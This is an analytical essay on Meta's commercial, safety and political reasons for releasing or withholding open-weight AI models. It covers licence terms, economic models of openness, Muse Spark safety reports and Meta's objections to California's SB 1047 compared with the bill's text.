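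Gwern describes how Wizards of the Coast, the game publisher that owns Dungeons & Dragons, went through both stages. In 2000 it let other companies use the game's core rules, and said openly that this would help the game beat its competitors and sell more copies of its expensive rulebook. The game became hugely popular. In late 2022 the company tried to impose a more restrictive licence, and it backed down only when other publishers threatened to leave and fight it in court.

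The example leaves out the cost of making the free model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate of about $170 million for the computing used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta would have earned more than that from a 0.1% increase in its 2025 advertising revenue. It also wanted Llama for its own apps, so it would have paid for much of the training anyway. The main additional drawbacks of publishing the model were the sales Meta gave up, which were close to nothing in 2024, and the help it gave competitors.

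In the example, the only service seller keeps the whole benefit, but a free Llama also helps companies that compete with Meta for advertising, which is a real drawback. Llama's licence requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission first, but smaller competitors don't have to. The strategy makes most sense for a company so large that its own share of the benefit covers the cost.

### Are AI models complements to advertising?

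The simple story doesn't explain why Meta would publish a model, because Meta can use one without publishing it. A closed model on its own servers can rank posts and place advertisements just as well, and in the example, the firm that owns both products earns 3,600 without giving anything away. Publishing a model pays only if other people's use of cheap models brings business to Meta.

Cheap AI tools might increase the use of Meta's services. A small shop that can produce a decent video advertisement for a few cents may buy more advertising. The tools also let people make more things to post and let businesses answer customers automatically on WhatsApp. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, since Meta's advertising has been growing for many other reasons.

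Models can also be substitutes for Meta's products. Talking to a chatbot takes time that people could spend on Instagram, and a company that runs a popular chatbot can sell advertisements too. If free models mostly help newcomers build products that compete for people's attention, Meta is subsidising its own competition. Both effects are probably real, with the balance depending on what people build.

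*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) takes a looser view that avoids this problem. For OpenAI a leading model is the goal of the business, while Meta may treat advanced AI as a tool for its other goals. That is surely right, but it mostly explains why Meta had little to lose from openness. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) drew the same contrast between start-ups, which rarely open their models because access is their main product, and big companies with other services to sell. Several Chinese start-ups are exceptions, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which sell access to models whose weights they also publish.

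Share prices offer a rough check on whether cheap models help Meta. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared market movements around two strong Chinese open-weight releases. When investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, Meta's shares rose 1.9% while the Nasdaq 100 index fell 3.0%. Around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, Meta fell 5.2% and the index 3.1%. The pattern is consistent with cheap models helping Meta in 2025 and threatening it once it had begun selling access to its own. But there are only two observations, both from earnings season, and the later one also coincided with renewed escalation between the United States and Iran. Taboga himself does not interpret the movements as effects of the releases.

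The movements among Chinese companies in July 2026 were much larger. Zhipu AI, whose business depends on its models, lost 35.1%, and MiniMax lost 17.1%. Tencent, which like Meta owns social apps and sells advertising on them, lost 1.3%. Having another business evidently protects a company when models get cheap. Under the complement argument, though, such a company should gain, and Tencent did not.

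### What is left to make cheap

Open releases seem to push down rivals' prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports measurable price cuts at closed competitors after each major open release. Some of those cuts would have come anyway, since prices in this market have fallen about 600-fold, but they are consistent with the strategy, which requires rivals' prices to fall.

Other companies are now driving down model prices, so Meta has less reason to pay for developing models and giving them away. DeepSeek R1 launched at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for its comparable reasoning model. In the worked example, suppose Chinese competition has already cut the model's price from 40 to 10. The service seller then charges 55 and earns 3,025. Making the model free would raise those earnings by only 575, compared with 2,000 when the model's price was 40.

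However, cheap models have not taken over the whole market. Eastwood, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported research finding that closed models had about 80% of usage, although they cost six times as much as open models that reached about 90% of their performance. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that closed models kept the high-value tasks and open ones took the cheap, high-volume work. Customers were paying for reliability, support and not having to switch. According to Taboga, closed models from the four leading American labs had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, though the number of tokens they processed had grown nearly fortyfold in eighteen months.

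So only the top of the market is still expensive, and to lower prices there a company would have to publish a model about as good as the best closed ones. It could sell such a model instead, so the complement argument is weakest where prices have the most room to fall.

Meta might still win customers who will not use Chinese models. Australia has barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems, and banks and hospitals have their own reasons for caution. Those customers would value an American alternative, and Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. This demand is limited, though, because anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model on an American server without sending data to China, which leaves distrust of the model itself as the reason to avoid it.

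### Platforms, outside developers and recruits

Meta could profit from openness even if cheap models did nothing for its advertising. One reason is that openness could help it avoid depending on a rival, a concern Zuckerberg traced to his experience with Apple. Gwern gives the similar example of Valve, which runs Steam, the main shop for computer games. Nearly all of Valve's customers used Microsoft's Windows, so Valve put money into the free system Linux, partly as a backup in case Microsoft tried to force Steam out of the market. A backup is worth having even if nobody ends up using it, and it need not be cheaper than what it replaces.

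Independence from OpenAI is a better argument for Meta to build models than to publish them, since a closed Llama would also have provided it. Publishing helps Meta if it leads the industry to build tools around Meta's designs rather than a competitor's. That benefit depends on other people adopting the model, so Meta would want to release good models on generous terms, at least until its designs became the standard.

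Outside developers may also improve Meta's models. They find cheaper ways to run them and publish what they learn, which Meta can use in the next version. A company with this motive would want the improvements for itself, and Llama 2's licence looks like an attempt to reserve them. Rickard, in *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?*, points to a clause forbidding anyone to use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A company that believed in openness, or that only wanted models to be cheap, would have little reason to include such a clause.

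Rickard also lists recruiting and retaining top researchers among the reasons to open a model. Researchers like others to see and use their work, and many came from universities, where careers depend on publishing. This motive is plausible, but a blogger's list is weak evidence. It would also explain published papers and research models better than the release of an expensive flagship model.

### Formal models of open release

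*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) analyzes release as a trade-off in which a company gives up sales of access but gains faster progress from outsiders' work. The theory predicts that a company will release a model only when its lead over free alternatives is modest, and that its willingness to do so rises with its size up to a point, then falls. In Habibi's data, companies were less likely to open a model the further ahead of its rivals it was, and large technology companies were more likely than others to open theirs. Research activity also increased after the release of an advanced model, which gives some support to the assumption that companies benefit from outsiders' work.

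In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate that the immediate gains from openness cover less than half its immediate cost. The rest of the return comes later, as outside developers' work improves the next model and attracts more users. For Meta, they could not distinguish the immediate gain from zero, but for Alibaba's Qwen models it was clearly positive.

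They also estimate how openness affects the number of developers who adopt a model. On their scale, the effect is

6.453 − 14.923 × quality.

More openness attracts developers to an ordinary model but deters them once the model's quality score passes about 0.43. The median model scores 0.169 and the best scores 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models are too big for most people to run themselves, which is close to what Zuckerberg told investors in 2025.

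These numbers deserve some caution, since the link between outside developers and later quality rests on 62 observations. More important for the question of motive, the method assumes that each company chose the degree of openness that would maximise its profit, and infers the benefits from that choice. If Zuckerberg had published Llama out of conviction and at a loss, the method could not have detected it and might have counted his conviction as expected future profit.

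Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that charges a fee for its model and knows a competitor will arrive later. Between them stands a business that adapts the model for its own customers. Openness makes adaptation cheaper and so brings in more use now, but some of what the developer discloses will also make it easier to adapt the competitor's model. The business meanwhile gains experience with the original model, which makes it more reluctant to leave. The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience is worth:

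- If it is worth little, the developer cannot keep the customer, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can.
- If it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee and restricts openness, to make leaving harder.
- If it is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and opens up again, though not completely, because the customer is unlikely to leave.

None of this describes Meta in 2024, which charged most Llama users nothing, but it fits better now that the company sells access. Xu and colleagues cite the launch of Muse Spark without downloadable weights as an example of a developer's openness changing with its position. They also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that would have charged a low fee to keep its customers may instead give up on keeping them and raise the fee.

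The most direct treatment of regulation is by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. They consider a law that penalises developers unless their models are open enough to qualify for an exemption. A developer is indifferent between staying closed and opening just enough when the penalty *p* satisfies

*p* = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − *c*α₁).

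Here θ is the degree of openness that the exemption requires, from 0 to 1. The base model's performance is α₀, and α₁ is its performance after another company has fine-tuned it. The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model is δ. The gain in reputation from openness is ε, and *c* is the cost of running the model for customers. The right-hand side is the developer's net loss from opening the model, which is the lost revenue plus the work of releasing the model safely, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on servers. This loss is generally larger for stronger models, so it takes a bigger penalty to persuade their owners to open them.

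SB 1047 would have had the opposite effect by adding to the cost of release. Qiu and colleagues did not model that kind of law, but they count managing an open model's safety risks as part of the cost of releasing it. Their equation therefore implies that if a law raises that cost, fewer models will be released openly.

Nearly all this work leaves out the motive people most often attribute to Meta. Qiu and colleagues include no competing developer whose prices a release could undercut. Xu and colleagues assume the developer's income comes from licence fees, and Jamison and Yu include no separate advertising business. The closest is a 2025 model by Leisten, summarised by Jamison and Yu, in which a company gives its AI model away and earns money from a complementary service. This pays when the service is profitable enough and outside applications increase demand for it. But the service is something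 like hosting, which people buy to use the AI model, and advertising is a much more distant complement.

### Which bills would get in the way

The obvious threat to this strategy is a rule that makes developers legally responsible for what other people do with downloaded copies. A company that sells access can raise its price to cover the expected legal cost, but a company that publishes weights can't pass that cost on because it collects nothing from the people who download them. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down copies they don't hold would be even worse, since no developer could comply after a release.

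Such rules can cost a company like this only a limited amount, because it can always stop publishing. In the worked example, it would lose at most 2,000 when the alternative is an expensive closed model, and at most 575 when cheap Chinese models are available. A company that publishes to make models cheap should therefore have fought rules on release hard in 2024 and should care less about them now. If Meta still fights them just as hard, it probably has another reason.

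Duties to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers cost about the same whether a model is open or closed. The cost doesn't grow with each use, so sellers have no reason to raise their prices. Meta may resent the expense, but the complement argument gives it no particular reason to object. A charge on every use would give it one, even if only closed rivals paid, because they would raise their prices. In the example, if the model's seller had to pay 12 for each unit, it would raise its price to 48, and the service seller's profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,296.

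A company pursuing this strategy should be happy with a strict bill that exempts open models, because its rivals would bear the burden while it offered customers a free alternative. The European Union's AI Act has an exemption of this kind for some documentation duties, though Qiu and colleagues note that the exemption excludes products that make money. The company should also oppose bans on Chinese models, though that position would not distinguish Meta from most other American AI labs. Taboga reports that in July 2026 a large coalition that included most of these labs signed a letter against blanket restrictions.

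Meta's other commercial reasons for openness give it less cause to fight a bill like SB 1047. It can attract recruits and outside developers with smaller models, and SB 1047 would not have applied to models below its threshold. Only the goal of avoiding dependence on a rival's platform really requires Meta to publish a model near the frontier.

Rules on how chatbots treat children apply to the chatbot service and hardly affect the price of models. If Meta opposes these rules as strongly as it opposed SB 1047, the economics of complements will not explain its opposition.

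## What Meta has released, withheld and charged for

If Meta releases its model weights mainly for commercial reasons, it should release fewer of them as its models become worth selling. Since 2023 Meta has trailed its rivals, nearly caught up, fallen behind again and lately become a serious competitor, so comparing what it released at each stage should help test this.

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Main terms |
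|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved researchers, who got the weights | No commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone, by download | Free, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users; no using outputs to improve other language models |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Anyone, by download | As Llama 2, plus a "Built with" label |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone, by download | Outputs may train other models whose names begin with "Llama" |
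| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Anyone outside the EU, by download | Otherwise similar |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Users of Meta's apps, plus selected developers | Closed |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Developers, through a paid API | Closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Developers, through the API | Closed at first |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone, by download | Apache 2.0 |
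| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta's customers | Closed; Meta undecided about the weights |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Developers, through the API | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, by download | Free for most; large hosts need an agreement |

### Llama's licences

Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) dates Meta's open-weight strategy to February 2023, when the company launched the first Llama. Researchers had to apply for the weights and could not use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on the message board 4chan. Enthusiasts soon had the model running on laptops, and no disaster followed. Meta had therefore seen how people used the leaked weights before it released Llama 2 that July, with free commercial use for nearly everyone.

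Under the Llama 2 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release still had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A start-up that passed the limit later did not need one, so the clause affected only a few companies that were already very large, including Google, Microsoft and Apple.

Someone worried about concentrated power might want to exclude the largest companies, but probably wouldn't want one of them to decide whether the others get access. Zuckerberg gave investors a simpler reason the following week. He said cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be reselling Llama, and Meta ought to get part of the revenue. He did not expect this to bring in much money in the near term.

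In March 2025, an unredacted filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors who objected to Meta training on their books, showed that Meta took a percentage of what companies earned by hosting Llama. The filing did not identify which hosts paid, or how much. Other documents in the case included a 2024 forecast that generative AI products would bring Meta $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025, but did not define which products counted. The authors' lawyers had a reason to present such evidence, since courts are less likely to excuse commercial copying, but Meta made the forecast itself.

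Zuckerberg told developers in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He was right about the scale, but he left out that Meta wanted a share of the revenue when other companies sold access. That fits poorly with the theory that Meta gave Llama away to make models cheap, because a cut of the hosts' revenue works like a small tax on every use. Meta seems to have wanted both cheap models and some income from them, and to have accepted a little less of each.

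The other unusual term in the Llama 2 licence, a ban on using the model's outputs to improve other language models, lasted a year. Meta kept it for Llama 3 in April 2024 and dropped it in July for Llama 3.1. Developers could then train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name and displayed "Built with Llama". Meta could hardly enforce the ban, since it is difficult to prove where a model's training text came from, and it got free advertising in return for dropping it. The change also gave many people a use for the 405-billion-parameter model, which few could afford to run, because they could use its outputs to train smaller models.

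This change encouraged people to make more models descended from Meta's. A company that believed in openness or wanted Llama to become the industry's standard would have made it, but one mainly afraid of lawsuits would not have.

When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it excluded people and companies based in the European Union from the license for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It had said that summer that regulation there was too unpredictable. Llama 4 had the same exclusion. Of all Meta's decisions about Llama, this one best fits a wish to avoid legal risk. It also makes the warning that SB 1047 would stop releases more credible, because Meta had actually withheld models from one market. But Meta gave up fairly little, since Europeans could still use products that others built on the models, and the same weights remained available everywhere else.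 Excluding California, where Meta has its headquarters, would have been much harder.

### The quarrel over "open source"

Within days of the Llama 2 release, the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling the model open source. The Initiative's definition forbids licences that discriminate against any person or group, which rules out the 700-million-user clause. It also forbids licences that discriminate against any field of use, which rules out Meta's acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses. The Initiative repeated its objection in 2025, adding the exclusion of Europeans. Meta also does not meet the training-data requirement in the Initiative's newer definition of open source AI.

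Meta replied that the older definitions do not suit AI and that nobody has agreed on a new one. This argument has some merit for training data, which includes trillions of words that Meta does not own and could not republish. It does not justify the licence's cap on users, because nothing about neural networks requires one, and Meta has since published a model without a cap.

The open-source label has legal as well as commercial value, because legislators write exemptions for open-source models and then have to decide which models qualify. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European exemption does not apply to models that the law classifies as carrying systemic risk, which would include a leading model. In Europe, then, winning the argument over the label would help Meta only with its less capable models.

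### Muse Spark and the paid interface

Llama 4 ended the first period of open releases. Meta released two versions in April 2025 and previewed a third, Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters, but never released it. Press reports at the time suggested that Behemoth was disappointing, though outsiders often cannot tell whether a company withheld a model for that reason or because it was dangerous or valuable.

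Two months later, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, in a $14 billion deal to rescue its AI work, as Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) recounts. His new lab produced Muse Spark, which Meta launched on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

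Accounts differ on when Meta began offering outsiders paid access because it opened the API in stages. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered a private API preview to "select users" in April. Everyone else had to use Meta's website or app, so for three months an ordinary developer had less access to Meta's best model than to OpenAI's. The public preview began on 9 July with Muse Spark 1.1, and July is the better date for when Meta began selling access to its models. Quartz (2026) described the public preview as the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models. That is true of direct sales, though Llama's hosts had been paying Meta a share for some time.

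Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, while it was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The simple version of the complement theory predicted that Meta would release open weights as long as it was behind. But Chinese companies were by then pushing prices down at no cost to Meta, so Meta could keep its own model to sell. A belief in openness would also have led Meta to release the weights, unless safety required keeping them closed.

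Meta still competed on price with Muse Spark 1.1, whose weights it did not release. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Three months later, Muse Wonder cost more than three times as much for input and nearly five times as much for output.

Meta also offered a much cheaper version of the service. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for the same weights as the regular Muse Spark 1.2, in exchange for letting Meta train on customers' inputs and outputs. Meta values that data enough to give up most of the regular price for it. Meta gets no such data when people run a model on their own computers, so publishing weights now has a drawback that hardly featured in the arguments of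 2024.

### The safety case for keeping a model closed

Meta has held models back for safety when it had no sales to protect and no obvious commercial reason to do so. In June 2023 it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from two seconds of audio, but did not release it because people might misuse it. A month later it released Llama 2 without its 34-billion-parameter version, saying it had not had time to test that version thoroughly for safety, although it did release one twice the size.

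Wang said in May 2026 that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. Meta had a commercial reason to withhold it, since it was preparing to sell access, but it had also published test results that support his claim. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were added. Meta's researchers could not rule out that it would materially help someone carry out an attack.

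The rating comes from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous models. Meta lists ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping a small group of unskilled people make a known chemical or biological weapon, and tests the model for the abilities each would require. A model that could contribute substantially is rated high risk, and Meta may release it only after showing that safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

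The safeguards a model needs depend on how it is released. Meta assumes that an attacker can only send requests to a closed model, including cleverly worded ones, but it must assume that an attacker can also retrain an open-weights model. Meta protected Muse Spark by training it to refuse dangerous requests, detecting users who persisted, and monitoring suspicious behaviour over longer periods. Detection and monitoring work only while the model runs on Meta's servers, and retraining can remove refusals. Meta had also filtered some dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that is harder to undo after the model is downloaded, but the model still received its high-risk rating. By Meta's own rules, Wang was probably right about the model as it stood in April.

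The same document also contains an argument for the other side, which is that anyone could already download a model about as dangerous as Muse Spark on two of three measures. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which it did not name, on tests of the practical obstacles that usually defeat attackers. On the chemical tests, Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best of the three scored 53.3. On the biological tests, an open-weight model scored 56.3 and Muse Spark scored 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation.

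Whether that matters depends on the comparison. An open Muse Spark would have added little to what attackers could already download, except in chemistry. Meta's framework mostly compares a model with a world that lacks general-purpose AI. That test is stricter, because one dangerous release doesn't justify another. It's also easier to defend, because if every lab could justify a release by pointing to the last open one, the standard would fall to that of the least careful lab.

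The framework explains why Meta might have to withhold a model, but it doesn't require Meta to publish one that passes. Final decisions may take other factors into account, and they are left to Wang, the chief AI officer, or to the director of alignment and risk, whom he supervises. Wang is also responsible for making Meta's models competitive, so one person may weigh both the danger of a release and the sales Meta would lose by it. Outsiders see only the result, and they can't infer from release dates which consideration drove a decision, because the abilities that make a model dangerous tend to be the ones that customers pay for.

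### Muse Glimmer and the models Meta kept

Meta resumed open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it compressed to under 20 gigabytes to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that it beat similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba on half of about two dozen tests. Meta trained it on text from its closed Muse Spark models, so users get some of the benefit of those models without being able to download them.

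The licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone sell the model, host it, alter it or train on its outputs, with no cap on users and without giving Meta a share of revenue. It is the most generous licence Meta has used. Meta also had less revenue to lose on this model than on its others, because a small model that runs on a laptop earns little through an API, and Google and Alibaba were already offering alternatives.

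The timing also suited Meta politically. On 10 August, five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights, it published Glimmer, along with a long essay by Zuckerberg on openness and a promise to release 1.2's weights as well. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* asked whether this was an attempt to win over users of personal computers or to influence policy. It could easily be both. The argument that regulation would hurt American open models is more persuasive to politicians if such models exist, and Meta had not published one for over a year. Because the release also supported Meta's political argument, it is weaker evidence that the company believes in openness than a release nobody was likely to notice.

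On 2 September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3. It said it still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. Wang considered 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's best public model at the time and ahead of every Chinese one. The commercial explanation predicts that Meta would hesitate to give away a leading model but not an older one.

Safety could also explain the hesitation, but only in part. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, says that the 1.2 model Meta eventually released shares its base model with 1.3. The base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its factual knowledge, including any about pathogens. Later training contributes more to skills such as carrying out a long cyberattack. Fear of cyberattacks might therefore justify keeping 1.3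 closed, but fear of biological weapons is harder to reconcile with the release of 1.2, which has the same base.

Meta's decision on when to publish the weights of 1.3 will be one of the better upcoming tests of its motives. It would be giving away something valuable if it published them while 1.3 was better than any other open model, but repeating what it did with 1.2 if it waited until a Chinese lab had published something better.

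In September Zuckerberg also criticised other labs for training advanced models and "not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He must have meant letting people use a model in some form, since Meta was withholding the weights of its own best models. Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October and withheld its weights too. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it similar to the leading models of OpenAI and Google on traditional benchmarks and behind only Anthropic's, which was Meta's strongest position in years.

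### Muse Spark Open

Three days later Meta published Muse Spark Open. It is version 1.2 with extra safety training. Only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters are active for any one token, so it costs much less to run than its size suggests. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, set out how it compares, using Meta's own figures:

- On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4, against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also beat it.
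- On MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose and use the right software tools, it scored 89.2, higher than any rival Meta listed, including the Chinese ones.
- On JobBench, a test of agents, it scored 61.8, about twice as much as the American open-weight models from Thinking Machines (31.1) and Nvidia (27.2).

Lambert placed it behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 overall, which had both been out for about two months or more. He still thought that Meta's model and a new one from the American start-up Reflection had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models. Without those two, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than any from the West.

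Meta gave up less by releasing the model than its size implies, because Chinese models of similar quality were already free to download and Meta had a better model to sell. It still lost some sales, because companies such as Together AI and Groq began offering almost the same model that Meta sold through its own API. A company interested only in API revenue would have avoided that competition. But Lambert reports that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, so Meta could expect many users in return.

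On safety, the release is hard to reconcile with Wang's statement in May, because Muse Spark Open is a later and stronger model than the one he called unsuitable. Muse Spark 1.1 came between the two, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out that, before safeguards, it posed a high risk from either biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Meta said in October that the extra training had produced strong safeguards, that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release, and that a full evaluation would follow. Under Meta's rules, that can be right only if the safeguards hold up when a capable attacker retrains the model, or if Meta had concluded that the underlying danger was smaller than it feared. Safeguards that survive such retraining would be an important result, and outside researchers can now test whether these do.

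Meta could have made 1.2 safer in those five months. Kimi K3 also came out during that time, in July, and reduced what Meta could hope to earn by keeping 1.2 to itself. Nobody outside Meta can tell from the dates which of these changed its mind.

The licence is more helpful, because some of its terms have nothing to do with safety. Riley reports that developers may adapt the model or use it in their own software for free, but that a company selling it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month across the company's whole business, which would exempt many more hosts. On either account the clause concerns money, and the danger of the model can't explain it, because someone planning an attack does not run a hosting company with that much revenue. The clause resembles the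 arrangement Zuckerberg described to investors in 2023, but that covered only a few giants, and this one also covers much smaller firms.

Other terms are familiar from Llama. Products must display a "Built with" label, a requirement Lambert says almost nobody complied with before, and the acceptable-use policy prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses. Lambert also says the conditions cover the model's outputs, which leaves it legally unclear whether developers can train other models on them. That fits poorly with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation two months earlier. The licence does not forbid such training, but a legally cautious company might well use Muse Glimmer or a Chinese model instead.

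Lambert thinks these complications are an unnecessary risk for a lab trying to win back users, though he expects many developers to ignore them and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. If he is right, Meta accepted slower adoption in exchange for a claim on hosts' revenue. That trade makes more sense for a company building a business in models than for one that wants above all to spread them.

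Wang has said that users may start small and then scale up. They could do this entirely with Meta's models, beginning with Glimmer on a laptop, moving to Muse Spark Open on a rented server and finally paying for Muse Wonder. The free models would then serve as samples for the paid one. This is risky for Meta, because a business that has learned to run its own weights can switch to Kimi K3 as easily as to Muse Wonder, and Meta cannot stop it.

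The hosting agreements also change what a law like SB 1047 would cost Meta. It can now set its fees for large hosts to cover some of the legal risk, but it can't do the same for people who run the model on their own machines.

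## Meta's objections to SB 1047 set against the bill's text

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Senator Wiener a five-page letter about SB 1047. He wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the letter as Meta's first public attack on AI regulation at the state level.

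Wiener amended SB 1047 on 5 June and again on 20 June, and press accounts date Sherman's letter only to a Tuesday that month. Because the amendments could affect whether an objection holds, it is fairest to check his objections against both June texts, and against the final text where Meta kept repeating them. The table draws on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis that marks the June changes line by line, and on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a record of the bill's progress that shows many of the August changes.

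| Provision | 5 June | 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | Those held by the developer or by operators of computing clusters, except under standard licences | Those the developer controls | Those the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuner becomes the responsible developer | After adding more than 25% of the original training compute | After adding 3 × 10^25 operations | After adding 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million |
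| Standard for safety measures | "Reasonable assurance", with an exemption for models judged harmless in advance | "Reasonable assurance", no exemption | "Reasonable care" |
| Guidance from outside bodies | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it | Developer must consider it |
| Outside audits | Optional | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |
| Large fines | For any violation | For any violation | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
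| Report to the state on compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |

### Which of Meta's models the bill would have covered

SB 1047 put no safety duties on a developer until it set out to train a covered model, so the size of Meta's models decides how much these objections mattered in practice. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token of text. Two of them run the token through the model, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's technical paper on Llama 3 gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model, which comes to

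6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

That agrees with the total Meta published, and it is 38% of the bill's compute threshold. Llama 3.1 probably met the $100 million cost condition, based on Stanford's estimate of about $170 million. But a covered model had to meet both conditions, so Meta could have released Llama 3.1 under SB 1047 exactly as it did.

Meta had good reason to expect the bill to affect it soon, because its next model might well have crossed the compute threshold. Meta said the largest Llama 3.1 model took almost 50 times as much training compute as the largest Llama 2, released only a year earlier. Another 2.6-fold increase would have reached the threshold, for example by training a model with 650 billion parameters on 26 trillion tokens. The committee's staff wrote in June that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the compute needed for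 the bill to cover them. Llama 3.1 came out five weeks later, having used nearly four times that much.

Meta's newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those add to the count of operations. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, so it would have reached 10^26 operations only after training on about 400 trillion tokens, roughly 25 times as many as Llama 3.1. It therefore probably fell below the bill's threshold, which would have stayed at 10^26 until 2027. This is not certain, because the rule of thumb for counting operations leaves out the later reinforcement learning that labs now use heavily.

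The Senate's May 2024 version might have covered it anyway, through the language on equal performance that Wiener had removed by 5 June. In hindsight, that removal was probably the most valuable concession to Meta, and it came before most of the public dispute.

### Objections that concern open weights

Sherman's phrase about unrealistic obligations fits several clauses. The one that had most upset open-source developers required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, which critics called a kill switch. If that requirement applied to every copy, no developer could publish a model's weights and still comply.

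The 5 June text did not go that far, though it was badly written. It covered copies held by the developer or by anyone operating a computing cluster (a large group of linked machines). It excluded models obtained under a licence, unless the owner had granted the licence at its discretion or negotiated it separately. The duty therefore did not extend to someone who downloaded Llama on the usual terms.

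But Meta also had less usual terms for the very largest companies and for the cloud hosts that shared revenue with it. Read literally, the shutdown requirement might have applied to a covered model running in their data centres, even though Meta could not switch it off. Meta's objection was therefore arguably right about its largest partners, although it was wrong about laptops.

The amendments of 20 June dealt with this by limiting the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", with an unmodified copy counting as a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". On 1 July Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that he had never intended the duty to reach copies outside the developer's control, and that the new wording made this "crystal clear". He was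 right that the amended bill clearly did not require a kill switch in downloaded models.

Under the same amendments, Meta would also have had to protect only the copies it controlled against theft and misuse, and to report safety incidents only for the original model and those copies. It would not have had to monitor how others used copies outside its control.

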